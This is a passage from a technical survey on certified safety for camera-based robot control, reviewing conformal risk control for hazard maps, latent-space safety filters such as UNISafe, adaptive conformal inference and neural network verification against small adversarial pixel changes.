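Violations occurred in 1.6% of car runs, so at least one premise of the theorem sometimes failed. The error bounds are a likely cause, since the fitting method allows some errors to lie above the curve. With 50 calibration images, the curve covered the error at 91.4% of test states. Coverage rose to 99% with 500 images and stayed there with 1,500. Conformal calibration, which Leeman and colleagues mention as an alternative, would give the bound a stated miss rate.

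They also tested VISION-SLS on the lidar racing task that Yang and colleagues used. It was safe in every run, compared with the 93% that Yang and colleagues reported. On a real wheeled robot in an office, it completed three runs using camera images without a collision.

VISION-SLS took 3.6 s to plan the car's route for a 4.5 s drive, although applying the finished plan to each new image is fast. It also replaces the policy instead of correcting it, so a team that has trained a policy by reinforcement learning cannot simply add VISION-SLS as a filter. Like the barrier methods, it needs equations of motion for quantities such as position and speed, whereas filters learned in a network's latent space don't need these equations.

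## Calibrated hazard maps in the agent's reward

A team without equations of motion can still use a certified error bound by building it into the reward. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a rover that plans its route on an overhead image. A network scores each pixel by how likely it is to be hazardous, and a calibrated cutoff on the scores determines which pixels the map marks as hazardous. The agent loses reward whenever it steps onto a marked pixel. The method, COPPOL, works with any standard learning algorithm for discrete actions.

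### Choosing the cutoff

Split conformal prediction counts each prediction as either right or wrong. That is too crude for a hazard map, because a map that misses one hazardous pixel out of 5,000 would count as a failure. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to losses that measure how wrong a prediction is. COPPOL's loss is the share of an image's hazardous pixels that the map leaves unmarked. If an image has 200 hazardous pixels and the map misses 30, the loss is 0.15.

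Let R be the average loss on n calibration images at a given cutoff. Lowering the cutoff marks more pixels, so R can only fall or stay the same. The rule picks the highest cutoff that satisfies

(nR + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, R may be at most 0.0909. Suppose the map misses an average of 14% of hazardous pixels at a cutoff of 0.5, 9.6% at 0.3 and 8.8% at 0.25. Of these three, the rule picks 0.25, although 0.3 also meets the 10% target on the calibration images. With only nine images, the map must not miss any hazardous pixels in them. With eight, no cutoff qualifies, so the rule marks the whole image as hazardous.

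The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new image as having the worst possible loss. To see why this works, suppose we knew the labels of all 100 images, including the new one, and picked the highest cutoff at which their average loss is at most 0.1. This cutoff doesn't depend on which image is new. Under exchangeability, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss on the new image is at most 0.1. The actual rule never picks a higher cutoff than this, because it sets the new image's loss to 1, the highest it could be.

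The proof requires a loss that never rises as the map marks more terrain. The share of marked pixels that are false alarms can rise or fall, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can miss its target by almost any amount for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for these losses and applies them to false alarms in tumour images.

For independent images and a loss that changes smoothly enough with the cutoff, the expected loss is also at least α − 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, it lies between 9.8% and 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random splits of a set of gut polyp images and found an average miss rate of 9.87%. A correctly calibrated map should therefore miss about as much as α allows, which gives a way to check COPPOL's results.

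### More hazards found, more false alarms

Bethell and colleagues tested two versions of COPPOL on lunar craters and on bodies of water in satellite images. CRC applies the rule above. MC-CP combines conformal calibration with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off. The researchers compared both versions with the same kind of network at a fixed cutoff, with and without dropout. In the table, coverage is the share of hazardous pixels that the map marks, and precision is the share of marked pixels that are hazardous.

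| Map | Crater coverage | Crater precision | Water coverage | Water precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 10.4% | 44.6% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Fixed cutoff with dropout | 6.2% | 48.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| CRC | 43.0% | 26.6% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| MC-CP | 69.3% | 25.7% | 99.7% | 72.9% |

On craters, these averages imply that MC-CP marks roughly 2.7 times as many pixels as are hazardous, and that about three quarters of the marked pixels are harmless. The gain looks smaller when counted in whole craters instead of pixels. The fixed cutoff found 60% of craters, CRC found 72% and MC-CP found 80%.

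Bethell and colleagues state neither α nor the number of calibration images, so readers can't check directly whether the maps met their target. The results make it doubtful. CRC missed 57% of crater pixels, which satisfies the guarantee only if α was about 0.57 or more, a strange choice for a safety system. The same α can't explain why CRC's coverage rose on water. The fixed cutoff already missed only about 5% of water pixels, so α = 0.57 would not have required a lower cutoff. Either the two datasets had very different targets, or the guarantee failed on craters, or the reported coverage is not the quantity that the rule controlled. The large difference between CRC and MC-CP is also odd, since two maps calibrated to the same miss rate should have about the same coverage.

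The crater data may explain part of this. Silburt, Ali-Dib and colleagues (2018) compiled the dataset for *Lunar Crater Identification via Deep Learning* and drew each crater as a ring one pixel thick. Bethell and colleagues mention missed crater rims, which suggests that they kept this format. If so, a predicted ring whose radius is one pixel too large misses nearly every hazardous pixel, even though it locates the crater quite well. Silburt and colleagues also took their training, validation and test images from three separate regions of the Moon. If the calibration and test images for COPPOL came from different regions, they were not exchangeable.

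The labels are also incomplete, because one of the two crater catalogues behind them omits an estimated 12% of craters. Some of COPPOL's false alarms may therefore be real craters, and the guarantee covers only labelled hazards. The inputs are elevation maps, which Silburt and colleagues chose because sunlight does not affect them, so the lunar test leaves out the shadows and glare that make camera images difficult.

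Better training could reduce false alarms. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) describes a way to include the calibration step in fine-tuning, so that the network learns to do well at the cutoff it will use. On polyp images, this lowered the false positive rate by 23–42% on average compared with only calibrating the original network, while keeping the miss rate at its target.

### What the penalty is worth

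The agent moves one pixel at a time in one of four directions. On unmarked ground, it receives a reward of 0.95 for a step towards the goal and a penalty of 1.05 for a step away. A step onto a marked pixel brings the same 1.05 penalty in any direction, and reaching the goal brings a bonus of 50. Stepping into a marked crater therefore has the same immediate penalty as taking one step away from the goal on unmarked ground. The shield built by Scarbro and colleagues would remove a dangerous step from the permitted actions, whereas COPPOL only penalises it.

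Whether this penalty is large enough depends on how much the agent values later rewards. Suppose a marked rim one pixel thick lies directly ahead. Crossing it earns −1.05 instead of 0.95, a loss of 2. To go round it, the agent takes some steps away from the goal and as many back, losing 0.1 for each pixel to the side. If later rewards count in full, the agent should take any detour of less than 20 pixels to the side. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the goal 100 steps away, a detour also delays all later rewards, so even with a perfect hazard map the agent does better to cross the rim into the crater than to move two pixels to the side.

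Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. In one of their examples, the task is to choose an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. If the limit is replaced by a penalty of c times sin x, added to cos x, no value of c gives that answer. The best angle is 90 degrees for any c below 1, which exceeds the limit, and 0 degrees for any c above 1, which is needlessly cautious.

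This objection is weaker for a small grid world like COPPOL's. If the policy may randomise, the constrained problem is a linear program, and for some penalty the constrained optimum is one of the policies that maximise the penalised reward. But the designer still has to find that penalty, which took seven full training runs in a task Ramirez and colleagues describe. They also point out that lowering a penalty relaxes the safety requirement but can look like routine tuning.

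As an alternative, they suggest stating the limit explicitly and adjusting the penalty during training. In this Lagrangian approach, the penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. For example, a rover's designer could require that at most 1% of steps land on marked terrain. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint met in training may not hold on new data. Here the constraint would also apply only to marked pixels, so the agent could still enter hazards that the map misses.

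### Less time in craters during training

Bethell and colleagues trained agents in four lunar scenes and four water scenes. They give the most detail for the third lunar scene, where agents using either fixed-cutoff map spent about a third of their training time in real hazards. With CRC, the share fell to a fifth. With MC-CP, the reported share is about 0.075%, but this may be a fraction printed as a percentage, which would make the true figure 7.5%. Agents with the calibrated maps stayed about 8 pixels from the nearest crater on average, compared with 6 for the others. The paper's introduction claims they stayed two to three times as far away, but these figures show an increase of about a third.

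The extra caution had little effect on performance. In every lunar scene, all four kinds of agent reached the goal in nearly every episode after about 40,000 training steps. In one water scene, the fixed-cutoff map already kept time in hazards close to zero, so COPPOL only added distance. Agents given the whole map as an image learned a little more slowly at first than those given a short list of distances and directions, but the differences in safety were similar for both groups.

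These results show that an agent is safer when its map marks more of the hazards, but not that it needs conformal calibration, because Bethell and colleagues did not try lowering the fixed cutoff or widening the marked areas by a few pixels. A map that misses 90% of crater pixels is also a weak baseline. Since the agents still entered hazards during training, COPPOL is unsuitable for learning on a real rover, which a single mistake could destroy.

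### A small gap can catch every route

COPPOL's guarantee covers the average share of missed pixels, and a route can be much less safe than this share suggests. Suppose a river runs right across the image and the map misses one stretch containing 10% of the river's pixels. On the map, that stretch looks like a bridge. An agent trained to reach the far bank without a penalty will drive into the water there in every episode. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the agent searches for routes that avoid penalties.

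The loss also counts all hazardous pixels equally. In an image with a lake of 990 pixels and a pit of 10, a map that misses only the pit has a loss of 0.01. Like coverage, the miss rate is an average over images, so it can hide failures on one kind of image. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, 2024) applies conformal risk control to maps with several classes of object, and its guarantee is also an average. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes averaging over subgroups instead, which gives rare subgroups more influence on the cutoff, so a subgroup of small pits could count as much as a subgroup of lakes.

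PWC avoids the river problem by calibrating on the worst error anywhere in a room. COPPOL could do something equivalent by counting an image as a failure if the map left open any route through a hazard. That would give a guarantee about routes, but with one-pixel rims and a network this inaccurate, the calibrated map would probably mark almost everything as hazardous.

### Noise in the distances, not in the images

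Bethell and colleagues say that COPPOL is robust to distribution shift. They tested this by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of one pixel, to the four distance values that the agent received at each step. The agents with calibrated maps still kept further from craters and spent less time in them. But the image, the network's scores and the hazard map stayed the same, so the test doesn't show what happens to the miss rate when the terrain or the sensor changes. It shows that the policy tolerates slightly wrong distances. An agent that stays 8 pixels away has room for a one-pixel error.

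The theoretical guarantee weakens quickly under distribution shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most α plus one term for each calibration image, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much that image's distribution differs from the new one's. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, a difference of 0.001 for each image raises the limit to about 0.2, and a difference of 0.01 raises it above 1, where it no longer constrains the loss. If the designer knows how the mix of images will change, giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones restores the original guarantee. This works for a rover that will see more craters than before, provided the same kind of image still has the same kind of hazards, but not for a type of terrain that the calibration set lacks.

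### Telling the agent when its perception is unreliable

COPPOL turns uncertainty into a map with a hard edge, so the agent can't distinguish a certain hazard from a doubtful one. Another option is to add a measure of uncertainty to the policy's input and let the policy learn how to use it. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze et al., 2025) tested this under ideal conditions. A simulated car had to drive 150 m along a straight road as fast as possible without hitting anything, using only the accelerator and brake. Its view of the road was a coarse overhead map, from which the experimenters sometimes deleted other vehicles, including the slow car directly ahead.

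They trained one agent on accurate maps and two on maps with deletions. One of these two also received a code identifying exactly which vehicles were missing. No real perception model could provide perfect information about its own errors. In the mixed test, the type of deletion changed at random every 50 to 400 time steps. Each agent drove 60 test episodes per condition.

| Agent | Finished, accurate map | Finished, mixed test | Distance to car ahead, mixed test | Share of braking, mixed test |
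|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on accurate maps | 85% | 0% | 22.7 m | 22% |
| Trained with deletions, not told | 70% | 58.3% | 38.4 m | 70% |
| Trained with deletions, told | 60% | 33.3% | 29.4 m | 57% |

Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent adapts better to the situation and generally finishes its task faster while accounting for risks. The agent did adapt, closing the gap when the code showed that the car ahead was visible and slowly falling back when the car vanished from the map. In the mixed test it drove about a third faster than the uninformed agent. But it also finished 25 percentage points fewer of its drives, so its average episode was shorter partly because some drives ended early. It did worse than the uninformed agent even with an accurate map.

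The reward probably encouraged this. Each metre of progress earned 3 to 5 points, depending on the time, while a collision deducted 50, as many as 10 to 17 m of driving earned, and forfeited whatever the rest of the route would have earned. An agent with information about when its view is reliable can use it to drive more safely or faster, and this reward favoured speed. Chance may also have contributed, since each row of the table describes a single selected agent, and another training run might have turned out differently.

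Calibrated uncertainty can also serve as an input. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) proposes giving the policy a conformal quantile, a running measure of how large recent errors have been, or using this number to switch between a fast policy and a cautious one. The method has a convergence guarantee and outperformed five alternatives in tests on simulated driving and a real four-legged robot. Switching relies less on the reward, because the designer decides in advance that high uncertainty triggers the cautious policy.

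Research in Estonia's *A robot that knows what it doesn't know* (2026) describes a planner with the same rule built in. A network uses a single camera image to predict a range of distances to the nearest obstacle for each possible movement, and the planner leaves more room where the range is wide. Training compares these ranges with what happened and corrects those that were too wide or too narrow. On a wheeled robot and a quadcopter, this calibration step cut collisions to about a quarter. No theorem bounds the remaining error, but the experiments isolate the effect of calibration, which COPPOL's do not.

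## Safety filters inside a learned world model

A latent safety filter learns what failure looks like from labelled images and which actions lead to it from recorded runs. It can be used for tasks that have neither the hazard map that COPPOL needs nor the equations of motion that barrier filters need, such as a robot arm pulling a block out of a Jenga tower. Whether the tower falls depends on friction and balance, which are hard to describe as a list of coordinates, but anyone can see from a photograph that it has fallen.

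### Forecasting from images

A world model is a set of networks that compress camera images into an internal, or latent, state and predict how each action will change it. The prediction needs no new image, so an agent can try out a series of actions inside the model without moving. One model for a simulated robot arm compresses two images (98,304 numbers in total) and seven readings from the arm into 1,536 numbers, none of which an engineer can read as a position or a speed.

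Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, used learned world models to estimate how likely a camera-controlled system is to be safe a given number of steps later. For a simulated racing car, "safe" meant on the track. They grouped similar predictions into bins and bounded the gap between each bin's average prediction and the share of its cases that turned out safe. If the average is 0.90 and the bound is 0.05, the interval runs from 0.85 to 0.95. The bound is meant to hold for a share 1 − α of new samples from the bin, not for single images. The printed algorithm seems to contain a mistake. With 100 sampled errors and α = 0.1, it picks the 46th smallest as the bound, whereas the usual conformal formula picks the 91st.

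Mao and colleagues left open what the system should do when the chance of staying safe is low. A forecast for the current controller also doesn't show whether a different action could still prevent an accident.

### Which states can still avoid failure

Reachability analysis works out which states can still avoid failure if the system acts as safely as possible. Let ℓ(s) be a number that is negative when state s is itself a failure. The value V(s) is the lowest ℓ that the system will meet from s onwards under the safest possible actions:

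V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. For the wall robot, ℓ can be the distance to the wall. At 0.30 m and 1 m/s, full braking stops the robot with 0.05 m to spare, so V is 0.05. At 0.20 m, ℓ is still positive, but V is negative because even full braking ends in the wall. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains, a negative V means that the system will fail whatever it does.

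For a system with two or three variables and known equations, a computer can calculate V on a grid. A grid over 1,536 numbers is impossible, so latent filters learn V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies ℓ. The learning agent starts from recorded situations, tries actions in the model and corrects its estimate of V after each step. It keeps track of the worst moment instead of adding up rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. A discount factor just below one makes the updates converge. Training produces both V and a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest V.

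At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the task policy's proposed action. If V at that state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. This switch is abrupt. A barrier function would allow gentler corrections, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and Man, 2025) shows that values learned this way don't work as barrier functions.

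### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of the car entering a certain hazard. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into the hazard, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot, so a filter would have rated the drive as safe. The fallback policy can learn to exploit such errors, much as COPPOL's agent can exploit gaps in its hazard map.

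Their filter, UNISafe, uses an ensemble of small networks to detect such predictions: five for the robot arm and ten for the car. Each network predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution with a mean and a spread. The uncertainty score u is

u = entropy of the averaged distribution − average entropy of the separate distributions

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is zero, even if that distribution is wide because the outcome is noisy. If each network predicts a narrow distribution around a different outcome, u is large. For example, if two networks predict a single number with means 0.4 apart, u is 0.67 when each has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.12 when each has a standard deviation of 0.4.

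The score depends on both the current latent state and the action. Scoring only the predicted state would miss the jumping car, because the place where it reappears looks familiar.

Conformal prediction sets the cutoff τ above which a prediction counts as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues calibrate τ over whole runs, much as PWC calibrates over whole rooms. However, they score each run by the value of u that only a small share of its steps exceed, rather than by its highest u. They then replace ℓ with the smaller of ℓ and a positive multiple of τ − u, which is negative whenever u exceeds τ. In the learned V, an unfamiliar prediction therefore counts as a failure, just as a fallen tower does, and the fallback policy learns to steer away from both in advance.

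The fallback policy takes over if u for the proposed action exceeds τ or if V after that action is too low. An extended version halts the robot and asks for help if the fallback action is unfamiliar.

### The theorem limits false alarms

For Jenga, Seo and colleagues used 30 calibration runs and α = 0.1, which makes τ the 28th smallest of the 30 run scores. They set each run's score so that at most 10% of its steps exceed it. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 90%, that at most 10% of the predictions in a new run of the same kind will count as unfamiliar. With so few calibration runs, the true probability for a particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about 5 percentage points.

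The theorem limits false alarms, but not how many unfamiliar predictions the filter misses. A score that gave every prediction the same number would satisfy the theorem without detecting anything. Calibrating against misses would require a representative sample of everything the model has never seen.

The theorem also doesn't formally cover runs with the filter switched on, because changing the robot's actions causes distribution shift.

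Nothing else in UNISafe has a certified error bound. The world model, the failure classifier, the ensemble, V and the fallback policy are all learned, and a prediction with a low score can still be wrong. Seo and colleagues therefore claim a statistical assurance for only one component, not for the whole filter.

### From a simulated car to a real Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues compared the learned V with the true V in a simulated car task, where the true V could be calculated. Although none of the 1,000 recorded drives entered the hazard, UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe states. When τ was raised by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of unsafe states. The calibrated cutoff therefore worked well here, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

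In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data included 50 random drives, a few of which hit it. A filter without the uncertainty check mistook 30% of unsafe states for safe ones, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting points, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of runs and the other filter in 63%. Over all roughly 10,000 possible starts, however, UNISafe was no better, at 97% compared with 98% for the other filter. With 500 random drives in the data, the two filters classified states equally well. The researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the arena, which a robot with only a camera could not do.

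In the harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. A reinforcement learning policy proposed the actions. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Timed out | Steps changed by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| No uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
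| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, noise and ignorance combined | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures and raised the success rate, but one run in five still failed. The version that didn't separate noise from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge failed slightly less often but had many more timeouts. With a different policy, trained to imitate successful runs, the filter without the uncertainty check raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered it to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

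Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with a reward penalty for uncertainty. That policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks' size, weight and friction varied. Adding UNISafe to the same policy reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%. In these tests, blocking actions protected the robot much better than penalising them.

The filter for the hardware test learned from 720 recorded runs of a real arm with a Jenga tower, 90 of which had ended in failure. The test then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that had no uncertainty check, even though that filter had a stricter setting for V. The gap is too large to be chance, but UNISafe's 4 collapses in 50 replays are compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Every replayed sequence was a known failure, so the test doesn't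 measure how often UNISafe would stop a harmless move or how often the arm would finish the game. A human operator did manage delicate tilting and pulling with the filter on. The tower always had the same arrangement, and the model can't filter reliably for a different arrangement, though it can flag one as unfamiliar.

### Recalibrating while the robot runs

UNISafe's cutoff stays fixed once the robot is in use. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) leave V unchanged and adjust how much the filter relies on it. They consider UNISafe too cautious in unfamiliar but harmless places.

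After every step, their filter uses the new image to check its last prediction of V. If the prediction was too high, the error goes on a list. The filter allows the next task action only if its predicted value exceeds the usual threshold by a margin, which is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the listed errors. The working miss rate αₜ changes at every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. This is adaptive conformal inference, which does not require exchangeability. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01. As αₜ falls, the margin grows and the fallback policy takes over sooner. Near αₜ = 0 the margin becomes infinite, so the fallback always acts and no miss can occur until αₜ recovers. In the long run, therefore, at most a fifth of all steps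 are misses.

The rule controls only the running total of misses. Suppose αₜ starts at 0.2 and the filter makes 100 correct predictions followed by 25 misses. αₜ rises to 1.2, then returns to 0.2. The miss rate is exactly 20%, even if all 25 misses happened beside an obstacle. With these settings, the proved limit on the miss rate is also loose at first, at 37% after 100 steps and 21.7% after 1,000.

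A miss here means that the learned V was lower than the filter allowed for. A miss is not necessarily a collision, and an error in V can keep a collision from being counted as a miss. The fallback policy has no guarantee either, which is why Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. They also state the limit on misses for task actions alone, but this doesn't follow from their theorem. In one of their tests, the fallback chose the action at 424 of 1,000 steps. An overall limit of 200 misses would allow all 200 to occur in the 576 steps with task actions, a rate of 35%.

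In that test, a simulated car used camera images to drive to goals among obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, and "unsafe" means that the learned V was negative.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter was clearly better than the fixed one, although the car reached about four fifths fewer goals with either filter. But the table measures safety with the same V that the filters use, so hazards that V doesn't capture can't show up in the table.

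### Hazards missing from the latent state

A filter can react only to the information kept by the encoder, the network that compresses the images. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system whose latent model predicts perfectly and always indicates safety while the physical system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that works from the latent state can detect this, so neither an ensemble nor recalibration would help. Mootz et al. also prove that a latent certificate can carry over to the real system if the part of the motion that the encoder discards dies down by itself. The certificate then needs one margin for the model's prediction error and another for how much safety varies among states that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

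*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* shows the problem in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball past a block. The block is visible in the images, but a world model trained without safety labels ignored it. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on that model's latent state did not distinguish the safe scene from the unsafe one in any pair.

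This filter nevertheless has a stronger guarantee than UNISafe, because its calibration uses labelled unsafe actions. The threshold is the 11th smallest of 598 scores, so the filter accepts a new unsafe action of the same kind with probability at most 2%. If braking also keeps every recoverable state recoverable, one step from such a state leaves the recoverable set with probability at most 2%. In tests, the filter accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. It also refused 30% of safe actions.

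Adding the safety labels to the world model's own training barely helped. A separate encoder trained only on the labels did much better. Its filter accepted 3% of the unsafe actions caused by the block and refused 16% of safe ones. With this filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same as with no filter, and the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from about 48% to 7%. With a filter that used the original latent state, the planner reached only 39% of the goals. The 2% limit doesn't formally cover these runs, because the calibration used random pushes instead of the planner's.

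*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) extends calibration from single actions to whole plans. It builds tubes like those in VISION-SLS, but in the latent space, using calibrated bounds on the world model's error. It proves that these tubes contain the latent state with a stated probability. The experiments include a real robot handling a rope. Learned classifiers mark the forbidden regions of the latent space, so the rope's physical safety still depends on those classifiers and on which information the encoder keeps.

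## Proofs about the image network itself

Most of the error bounds so far came from testing a network on labelled images. But a trained network is a fixed formula, so a verifier can compute a range that contains every output the network can give for a set of images. Such a proof needs no calibration data and covers every image in the set, however rare, but the designer still has to describe the right set. VSRL used a theorem prover to check the braking rule and relied on the detector being accurate, whereas network verification aims to prove properties of the network itself.

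### From one neuron to a whole network

A typical neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron takes two pixels as inputs and its sum is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, where x₁ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The sum is lowest, at −0.1, when x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 0.6, and highest, at 0.5, when x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.4. The output therefore lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation for every neuron, layer by layer, using each layer's output ranges as the next layer's input ranges.

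The range is exact for this one neuron, but interval arithmetic can overestimate ranges in the next layer. Suppose two neurons compute 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ from the same pixels. Their ranges are 1.4 to 2.0 and 0.4 to 1.0. If a later neuron subtracts the second from the first, interval arithmetic gives 0.4 to 1.6. The true difference is 2x₂, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. The computed range is three times too wide because its extremes require x₁ to be 0.7 for one neuron and 0.5 for the other at the same time. Each further layer can widen the ranges in the same way.

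Large images make this worse. If a neuron reads 100 pixels with weights of ±0.1 and each pixel may change by 0.01, its sum can move by up to 0.1 in either direction. With 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, random noise typically has the same effect as with 100 pixels, but the worst case is ten times as large. An attacker could cause that worst case, so the range is tight at this neuron, but the layers where looseness builds up receive much wider intervals.

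Tighter methods track how each neuron depends on the pixels. Linear bounds enclose each output between two linear formulas, so in the subtraction above x₁ cancels and the answer is exact. They lose precision at neurons whose sum may be positive or negative, because no straight line fits the kink at zero. A verifier can remove that error by checking each case separately, but 20 such neurons give up to about a million combinations.

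Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, measured the difference on four simulated systems whose controllers were trained by reinforcement learning on 96-by-96-pixel images. The table gives averages for a cart that has to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright for 20 steps. The width is the size of the computed range for the safety margin, so smaller is better.

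| Method | Width | Time per set of starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.695 | 0.07 s |
| Fast linear bounds | 0.013 | 0.81 s |
| Full linear bounds | 0.010 | 53 s |
| Star sets | 0.010 | 894 s |

Geng and colleagues tried to cover all the cart's starting states in 800 seconds. Interval bounds settled none of the states, however finely they divided the set. Fast linear bounds with a good rule for dividing the set left only 8% unsettled.

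### An attacker who changes the pixels

The simplest set to describe contains every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount p in each pixel. An attacker might make such changes to mislead the network, and people would hardly notice them. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses this set to certify a driving agent. Earlier certificates for reinforcement learning showed that an attack could not change the agent's actions or push its total reward below some level. Wu and colleagues wanted to show that an attack could not cause a crash.

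They assume that the true state is known in training, as it is in a simulator. One network learns to predict the state from the image, and another learns the value of each action in that state. The certificate follows the effect of an attack through both:

1. For the current image, a verifier computes a range for the predicted state under any pixel change up to p. This gives a bound ε on how far the prediction can be from the one the network makes without an attack.
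2. For all predictions within ε, the verifier computes the lowest and highest value of each action. An action is possible unless its highest value is below another action's lowest.
3. A simulator carries out each possible action and produces the next image, and the procedure repeats for 5, 10 or 15 steps.
4. If none of these futures contains an unsafe state, the agent is safe against every attack up to p, and the procedure tries a larger p.

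Suppose that under attack the value of braking lies between 4.0 and 5.0, of holding speed between 3.8 and 4.6, and of changing lane between 2.0 and 3.5. The attacker may be able to make the agent hold its speed instead of braking but can't make it change lane, so the search has to follow what happens after braking and after holding speed.

Here ε limits only the error that the attack adds to the prediction. The prediction may be wrong even without an attack, but the certificate accounts for this because the simulator tracks the true state and checks it for collisions.

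The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, but only a few actions are usually possible under an attack. The search therefore had to examine less than 0.01% of the nodes in the tree of all action sequences over 10 steps, and less than 0.001% over 15 steps.

Wu and colleagues tested three simulated scenarios: a three-lane highway, a two-way road with oncoming traffic, and a highway with an exit. Depending on the scenario, the agent earned reward for speed, keeping to the right-hand lane or taking the exit. It was unsafe if it came within one unit of distance of another vehicle. The image network had to locate the two nearest vehicles, but not the agent, whose position was known.

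An agent with ordinary training earned high rewards but had almost no certified safety. Training it on attacked images didn't improve certification and often lowered its reward. Including the computed bounds in training worked. One penalty separates the value ranges of different actions, so that an attack can't change which action is best. Another pulls both ends of the predicted range towards the true state. If a car is 20 m away and the range under attack runs from 18 to 23 m, this penalty is 2² + 3² = 13. Results with either penalty alone varied by scenario, but a hybrid of the two gave high reward and certified safety in all three scenarios. Wu and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

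The certificate starts from one known state and depends on a deterministic simulator that can produce the images of every possible future. On a real road, nobody can run that search in advance, because nobody knows exactly what other drivers will do. The training also prepared the agent only for tiny attacks, which change a pixel by one to three brightness levels out of 255, while a shadow or the change from noon to dusk can alter it by dozens of levels.

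### Why calibration fails against an attacker

Conformal prediction can't replace these bounds, because it relies on exchangeability, which an attacker breaks by choosing disturbances for their effect. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) gives the usual justification for conformal guarantees in control, which is that the test runs have random starting points and disturbances, so they are independent and therefore exchangeable.

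Suppose one image in 10,000 makes the wall robot's network overestimate the distance by 2 m. The 99 calibration images will probably include no such image, and these images hardly affect average coverage. But if an attacker can produce them at will, the margin fails every time. Calibrating on attacked images protects only against the attack that produced them, and the attacker can switch to another.

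A verifier can restore the conformal guarantee for small pixel changes. If it proves that no change up to p can move the distance estimate by more than 0.10 m, widening the conformal margin from 0.15 m to 0.25 m preserves its 90% coverage. This holds only if the images would have been exchangeable without the attack. An attacker who can also choose where the robot goes, for example by blocking a corridor, could violate that condition by leading it to the places where its perception is worst.

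### A generator in place of the camera

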